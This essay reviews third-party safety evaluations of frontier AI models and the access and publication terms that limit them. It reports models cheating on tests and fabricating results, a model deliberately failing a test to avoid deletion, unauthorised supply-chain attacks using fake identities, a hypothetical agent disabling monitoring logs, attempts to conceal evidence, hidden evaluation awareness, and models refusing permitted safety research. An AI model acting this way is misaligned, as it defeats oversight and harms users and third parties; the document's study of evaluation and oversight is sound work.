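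Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the people and systems meant to control them, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would be visible in a model's reasoning. The access suits these questions well. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see relevant code and datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with the reasoning and rewards where available, and can query intermediate checkpoints. If a model became more deceptive halfway through training, Apollo would have a reasonable chance of finding which rewards preceded the change.

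OpenAI limits evaluators' access to agreed claims, models and periods. It can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold something merely because it looks bad. Almost anything interesting inside an AI company could count as intellectual property, so how much evaluators see depends largely on how OpenAI applies that exception.

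Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. This makes it hard for a worried employee to alert the evaluators without OpenAI knowing. According to Von Arx, none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule makes some sense because it keeps rumours out of the report, but it can also keep out a true statement if the only proof is in a file that Apollo can't open.

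Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limits an essential part of the agreement.

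Transluce has the narrower task of judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating instead of doing the task). From early December, its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts of earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

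Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take concerns to that committee directly. This is a safeguard if the committee's members are willing to act on what the public can't see. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access.

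METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts and see what the monitors flagged, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Such extensive access to a single run should let METR find failures that OpenAI's tests missed there, but it won't support conclusions about OpenAI's other models. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller, as Mother Jones reported. The two organisations had also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled what it would cover.

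Goodfire will analyse models during training and help to fix undesired behaviour. It will report to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Goodfire could make the models safer without ever telling outsiders clearly how safe they are.

| Agreement | People and time | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier | Varies | Information for narrow work | Only what Anthropic approves |
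| Anthropic, middle tier | Varies | More information | Reports without Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people | What an employee can see | Reports with limited redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Agreed models, checkpoints, training records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
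| OpenAI and Transluce | Approved staff, six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Results on released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Time not given in OpenAI's outline | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one large run | Not specified in OpenAI's outline |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Time not given in OpenAI's outline | The inside of models during training | Selected lessons; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

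### If an evaluator found a fault in an internal-only model

Suppose a developer's staff use a programming agent that nobody outside the company can buy. An evaluator reads the records of 4,000 tasks. In 12 of them, the agent switched off the logging that the company's monitor relies on, finished its work, and switched the logging back on. An engineer then tells the evaluator that the team noticed this a month ago and hasn't fixed it.

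In Anthropic's lowest tier, the public would learn about this only if Anthropic approved the report. In the middle tier, the evaluator could publish the fault without asking, if its narrower access had let it see the records. METR could also publish it, though Anthropic might redact how the agent disabled the logging. That would be reasonable because another agent, or a person, could copy the method. If Anthropic also removed the number 12, METR could object in public. Readers would then know about the fault and the disagreement, but they might not know how often the fault occurred.

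Apollo's second report is meant to cover internal use, so it would cover the fault if the agent was one of the agreed models. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the records as confidential, and Apollo could tell readers that they were missing. The engineer's remark would be harder to publish. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest that the team had known for a month. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could look for a dated warning in the monitoring records and publish that. If it found none, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

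Transluce could not publish the result, but it could report the same fault if the fault also appeared in a released model, and it could say that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee would get the full account. METR could find the fault at OpenAI only if it appeared in the training run that METR was examining. If the publication terms resembled those of the summer pilot, the public might get one vague sentence in a summary. Goodfire would tell OpenAI's researchers, who could start fixing the fault immediately. The public might later read about it as a lesson in interpretability, possibly with no indication of how serious it had been.

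The terms also affect how much a report that mentions no fault should reassure readers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an internal model has a fault, and that an evaluator would find it half the time. If the evaluator can publish freely, a clean report should lower the reader's estimate to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. If the developer would block half of such findings, the estimate should fall only to about 16%. Under Transluce's terms, no finding about an internal-only model can appear, so however good its six weeks of work were, the estimate should stay at 20% unless Transluce says the restrictions affected its conclusions.

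## What tests of unreleased models have found

OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but METR still couldn't produce a reliable numerical estimate of the model's capabilities because the model kept cheating.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol exposed information about the hidden tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run with the same agent software.

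METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
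| As success | Over 270 hours | None published |

The rule for counting cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Judged on this task alone, the model's time horizon would be below 16 hours in the first case, exactly 16 hours in the second and above 16 hours in the third.

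The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted attempts with cheating. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that best show where a very capable model starts to fail, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes pushed the estimate far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, probably because too few failures on long tasks remained to limit it.

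None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts overstates its ability if it cheats most on the tasks it can't solve. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

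METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so much of the evidence came from the company it was evaluating.

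OpenAI also had to approve METR's summary. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5

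In September 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without relying on a single number. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing it. METR had access to the model for 10 business days and gave it five tasks, including a restricted version of a popular competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of its reasoning about conceptual arguments.

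METR did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design among the evaluators that tested the model before release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. Six weeks later, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to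 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The November estimate doesn't strictly contradict Anthropic's September statement, because the interval includes values well below two and AI caused most, but not all, of the acceleration. The estimate is still much less reassuring than the statement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

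Five tasks could help METR judge what Opus 5.5 might do for a researcher, but they were a poor way to learn how fast Anthropic was already progressing, because that depends on its staff's daily work and on models it has not released. More time with the same tasks would not have solved this.

In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure in these models too.

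### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has had clearer results with hacking, where a model either takes control of a simulated network or doesn't. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

Three successes are enough to show that the model can do it. An attacker can also try again. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, a 30% success rate gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The improvement between checkpoints is less certain. If both versions had the same chance of success, luck would produce a gap this large in the later one's favour about 18% of the time.

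Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model might be able to attack computer networks. AISI's result gave this reason only limited support, because the simulated network was small and weakly defended, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes.

AISI also tested the hacking ability of a later model, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic reported the results in its system card. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, AISI found the model broadly similar to Mythos 5 but modestly worse. This roughly matched Anthropic's own tests, so it added confidence in the findings.

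By December, AISI had a much harder simulated network called Zero Energy. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a route through it for the models to find. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about five months old at the time, never succeeded.

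Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. But those conditions favoured the models, because AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake let the models start further inside the network than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network, unlike most organisations' networks, was small and had no cloud services or real users.

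GPT-6 Astra was already public when AISI published this result, and it is unclear from press accounts whether AISI tested either Astra model on Zero Energy before release. The result still shows how quickly a reassuring test can go out of date. A developer that planned its security around GPT-5.6 Sol's failure would have had only a few months before a new model made that failure irrelevant.

### Attacks that nobody had authorised

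A model that can attack a network may not do so unless told to. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it for unprompted attacks. It gave the model a simulated security exercise, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off, and watched whether it attacked software outside the exercise's scope.

GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

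The model often asked for permission before it attacked. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. When the model asked, it received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The wording of the reply makes the result harder to interpret, because a person told to use their best judgement might also think they had some freedom.

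AISI therefore rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation.

The main remaining doubt is whether the model recognised that it was in a simulation. A model that does might attack more freely than it would on the real internet. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into real systems that summer, so it would be unwise to assume that a model will misbehave only in simulations. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying it was "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block such attacks.

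AISI designed the test using information from earlier incidents. This is a good way to check whether a new model repeats an old failure, but AISI conceded that it does not reveal failures no earlier model has shown.

### Looking for sabotage in Claude Opus 4.5

Sabotage is harder to test for than an unauthorised attack because it is meant to look like an honest mistake. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, AISI tested an early snapshot of it alongside GPT-5 and two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. AISI could read the full chain of thought of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5.

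AISI used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the computer while the model being tested does the work. Petri's simulations were often unconvincing because, for example, they might include a tool that was suspiciously convenient for misbehaviour. AISI made them more realistic by imitating Claude Code's tools and instructions and telling the model being tested it was running inside Anthropic.

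In each scenario, the model's task was to change, improve or monitor an AI system, which was sometimes the model itself. Some goals were harmless, such as making the system better at mathematics. Others might conflict with the model's preferences, such as making the system less inclined to preserve itself. The model worked with a user in some scenarios and alone in others. It could quietly do the work badly if the goal conflicted with its preferences.

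AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automatic grader flagged a few attempts, but people reviewed a sample of these and judged every case in it a false alarm. In most of those cases, the model had given a reasonable justification for a choice that was not the best one. But AISI had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so it's hard to know how much sabotage the grader would miss.

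Instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the snapshot of Opus 4.5 frequently refused openly to help with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or that involved them in their own training. AISI's staff encountered this in their own work when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the study's scenarios because the research involved deception.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher knows about it and can find another way to do the work. It would still be a nuisance for a company relying on the model for safety research. Refusals also make the sabotage result somewhat less informative, since a model that refuses a task can't sabotage it. AISI's software handled refusals by returning to an earlier point in the conversation and trying again.

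Souly and colleagues also measured how often the models recognised that they were in a test. The snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first, and in 17.1% when it reasoned. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%.

AISI then asked the models directly to distinguish its simulations from real records of its staff using Claude Code. When the simulations contained ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, not much better than guessing, so the simulated computer was fairly convincing. The models did much better when the simulations contained the sabotage scenarios, often because the request was unusually sensitive, which made it unconvincing.

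This may be impossible to fix completely. A real request to retrain a model's values would also look unusual. If it made the model equally suspicious, the test would still represent real use fairly well, but companies rarely give models such tasks today, so this is hard to check. Souly and colleagues call their result initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

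### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, so Apollo had eight full working days before launch day, compared with the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice.

Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model showed so much evaluation awareness. A finding of no scheming would have been hardly any evidence of honesty, because a scheming model that recognises nearly every test can behave well and produce nearly the same record as an honest one. Bad behaviour would also have been ambiguous, since a model that recognises a scenario as a test might treat it as a game and play along.

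Apollo would have needed to build more convincing tests or find another way to study the model, and eight working days is very little time for either. Declining to give a formal assessment was sensible. Even with a long list of caveats, one would probably have reassured readers more than the evidence justified, because people remember conclusions better than caveats.

AISI's results for the same model show why this problem is likely to get worse. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The difference between the 80% and the 2.3% should not be read as the share of cases in which the model hid its awareness. If AISI used the same methods as in its sabotage study, the 80% measures how well the model can identify a test when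 asked, and the 2.3% measures how often it mentions one unprompted.

When a model writes that it may be in a test, evaluators can set that transcript aside or make the scenario more realistic. If the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it, they may not know that anything is wrong.

Capability tests can also be misleading. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3, while taking a chemistry test, found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed the test. Evaluators could tell because they could read its reasoning. If they had seen only the submitted answers, they might have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry.

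Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring. It argued that if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, and was willing to report them, the company would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. This argument is reasonable about OpenAI's openness but weaker about detection, because OpenAI might still miss misbehaviour that a model hid more carefully.

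METR may become more worried if a later model misbehaves much less, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. In one of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR concluded that an ordinary pre-release test could not determine whether a model had learned to avoid detection, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

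O'Brien also recommends giving evaluators more access, including to a model's activations. This could let them suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested and see how its behavior changes. Apollo would have needed time as well as access to do this with Opus 4.6.

### Faults in the safeguards

Tests of safeguards are less vulnerable to this problem. If a tester gets past a safeguard, it has failed, whether or not the model detected the test. The developer can then fix the fault and ask the tester to try again.

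In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless. Its experts then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI.

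Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the system worked, but CAISI found vulnerabilities by attacking the version that OpenAI had already released. The early access therefore contributed to the discovery but did not prevent the vulnerabilities from reaching the public. OpenAI presents the collaboration as an example of rapid feedback that resolves such faults. The collaboration did improve security, but it supports giving testers more time before release as much as it supports early access itself.

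AISI attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before release, and OpenAI strengthened them in response. This is the clearest case here of outsiders changing a product before its release, though OpenAI is the main source for what changed.

Safeguards can still be broken despite repeated testing and fixes to individual faults. AISI said in its first *Frontier AI trends report*, published in December 2025, that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. That much work will deter a casual user but not a determined group. AISI's testing may have contributed to the improvement,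 but developers were also working on their safeguards themselves.

### Sorting the results

The table separates faults that developers fixed from claims that the tests supported or weakened. It also shows which tests gave no usable answer.

| Test | Timing | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Before release | Faults fixed |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Early access before release, attacks after it | Faults fixed |
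| AISI on Mythos Preview | While Anthropic withheld it from the public | Claim confirmed: the model could carry out a long network attack |
| AISI on Claude Opus 5 | For the system card | Claim confirmed: its hacking ability was close to that of Mythos 5 |
| AISI on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.5 | Before release | Claim confirmed, weakly: no sabotage seen |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | Before release | Claim confirmed at first, then weakened by METR's November investigation |
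| AISI on GPT-6 Astra | Before release | Claim weakened: the model did not reliably stay within its instructions |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Before release | No usable conclusion |
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6 | Before release | No usable conclusion |

Some of these labels are debatable. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol did not produce a usable time horizon, but it did produce good evidence that the model cheats. That finding agrees with OpenAI's own system card, which, according to R&D World, acknowledged that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

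AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra weakened the ordinary expectation that a model will respect the limits of its task. They did not show that OpenAI's complete product, with all its safeguards on, would carry out the attacks.

The pattern suggests that outside tests are most useful when success is easy to recognise, as it is when a tester checks whether an attack worked. It is much harder to tell whether a model is honest, and skilled evaluators most often had to qualify their results or give none when they tested for honesty.

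### Whether any result changed a release

No published account of these tests documents a developer delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because of what an outside evaluator found. AISI's attacks led OpenAI to strengthen the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 before launch, but there is no evidence that they affected whether or when OpenAI released either product.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but there is no public evidence that AISI's tests influenced that decision. Anthropic announced it six days before AISI published its finding that the model could carry out a serious attack, and cited its own concerns about the model. AISI had probably started testing by then and may have shared early results, so it could have influenced the decision.

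In most of the other cases, the evaluator's findings gave the developer little reason to delay release. METR did not think GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI began offering the model to selected partners on 26 June, the day METR's summary appeared. AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.5. These cases don't show whether the developers would have acted on more serious findings.

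The GPT-6 Astra case is more informative because AISI found a serious problem before release and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI could argue that AISI had switched off the filters that block such attacks and that customers would get them switched on, which is a fair argument if the filters work. OpenAI may also have strengthened its safeguards in response without announcing it, since developers and evaluators don't usually publish what would have happened without a test.

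Anthropic could have given Apollo more time to test Opus 4.6, but it didn't. It had other evidence about the model's alignment, including its own tests and AISI's, so the release did not depend on Apollo alone. Another month also might not have been enough. A developer that promised to wait for a conclusive test of scheming might wait for years, because nobody yet knows how to build one that a capable model won't recognise.

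## What reviews of developers' internal evidence have found

When a test of a model is inconclusive, an evaluator can still check why the developer believes the risk is low. The developer usually has several arguments, such as that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that it has no lasting inclination to, and that staff would notice if it tried. If one argument is weak, the others may still be enough. An outside test of the model mostly addresses the first argument, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a test can fail to settle even that one.

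Much of the evidence for the other parts exists only inside the company. For example, a model whose reasoning never mentions deception seems much less reassuring if the developer penalised such mentions during training. Evaluators can't learn this from the model's answers, so they have to ask how the developer trained the model, what the monitors have recorded and how staff use the model, and they need some way to check the replies. METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5 was a step in this direction.

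Reviewing a developer's case is still narrower than investigating the risk from scratch. The developer chooses which dangers to discuss, so a reviewer who only checks its reasoning may miss dangers it left out. METR has drawn this distinction and wants outsiders to do both.

### Anthropic's pilot sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 might commit sabotage, meaning actions against human intentions that help bring about a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic described the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

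The report considered nine routes to a catastrophe, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. It used three general claims to argue against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

The review began on 20 August 2025 and took about ten weeks, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its teams, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind its earlier conclusion that Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger level for autonomy. It also let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early checkpoint.

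METR then sent Anthropic a checklist similar to the one OpenAI had answered. Its assumptions included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and that training had not penalised the model for reasoning openly about deception. METR asked for Anthropic's employees to be allowed to see the answers, and got permission to interview employees who had not seen them so that it could compare the two accounts. It had completed only one of these interviews by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

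The checklist did uncover a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published more on the subject in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. METR attributed the wrong answer to miscommunication inside the company. The episode is probably the best argument for letting reviewers ask follow-up questions, since a reviewer with only the documents would have had little reason to doubt the first answer.

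METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory act on a bad goal without putting it into words. For instance, training might have taught the model to recognise tests almost by instinct and behave well in them. Reasoning that showed no bad goal and good test results would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited, but that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. METR listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier draft of its review, and 3 and 9 in the final version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them in the meantime.

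Anthropic also asked METR to assess its redactions publicly. METR found them small, accurately marked and justified on balance. The most important redactions concerned how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. This matters because a modest increase makes a sudden jump in ability less likely. METR saw Anthropic's estimates but could not verify them directly.

The same problem affected much of the review. On publication, METR said that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the process. Such a developer could answer the checklist falsely and share only the documents that supported its answers, and one interview would be unlikely to expose it. The process is much better at catching honest mistakes than lies. This was tolerable because the model had limited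 abilities and its developer had little to hide.

### A survey of 16 employees

In March 2026, METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR then reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case, on the danger that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could no longer rule anything out because the model scored too well on them, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

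In May, METR concluded that this evidence was inadequate, for reasons given in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees would have given that answer even if each had privately put the chance at 40%, which is far from very low.

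Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, and Anthropic spoke only with people whose answers implied more risk. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out. METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, because of its own trials with programmers.

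The argument would have failed even with a perfect survey, because Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically long before it could do that, for example by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR's later findings at Anthropic support this. The Indian Express reported that human researchers were still in control of the work that autumn, although the pace of progress had nearly doubled.

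METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. This is reasonable, but some of the best evidence for the model's safety appeared only after its release. METR says it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information if it had needed to decide before the launch.

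Anthropic had the right to veto the review but did not use it. Anthropic was expected to respond by correcting the description of the survey, and METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that took the correction into account. The correction resolved one significant issue and one minor one, but not the other objections, including those about the 50% answer and about acceleration without full automation.

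In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review but had not. METR still reviewed two sections of Anthropic's report.

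### More access, more redactions

The first of these reviews covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, a risk for which Anthropic had itself raised its estimate from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They had only the internal version of the report. This is enough to find a gap in an argument, but a mistake like the one about the chain of thought in 2025 would be very hard to find, because that mistake came to light only when METR asked for more information.

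The November review was part of METR's 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic. The company had set an early warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place before reaching that threshold, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July, the date the report covered, was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

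This disagreement was more serious than the one in May because METR now doubted part of the conclusion, not just the evidence for it. If METR is right, the protections Anthropic had promised for that stage may have been due earlier than the company thought, though that would not necessarily mean the July models were dangerous.

The table compares the four reviews whose terms METR has set out most clearly.

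| Published | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the review | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, checklist, written answers and staff interviews | Review it before publication | Changed nothing |
| May 2026 | A supplement of internal evidence, correspondence, and material from an earlier review | Redact or veto it | Neither |
| October 2026 | The internal report only | Redact or veto it | Neither |
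| November 2026 | Private report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence from METR's accompanying assessment |

In November, METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Most of the reasoning behind that number is missing from the public version.

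In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

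His second reason is a good one, but it means that the more reviewers learn about how AI speeds up research, the less of it anyone can safely publish. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement most in the cases that matter most. The published evidence includes an estimate by employees who used Anthropic's best internal model that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. This estimate needs particular care because it came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had explained in May why such answers are unreliable. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's successive models are better evidence.

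### Four companies in one report

A review of one company can't show whether its rivals have the same problem. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. Each company gave METR access to its internal models, along with non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with its own tests of public models, the companies' system cards and the exercise in which a METR employee had worked inside Anthropic.

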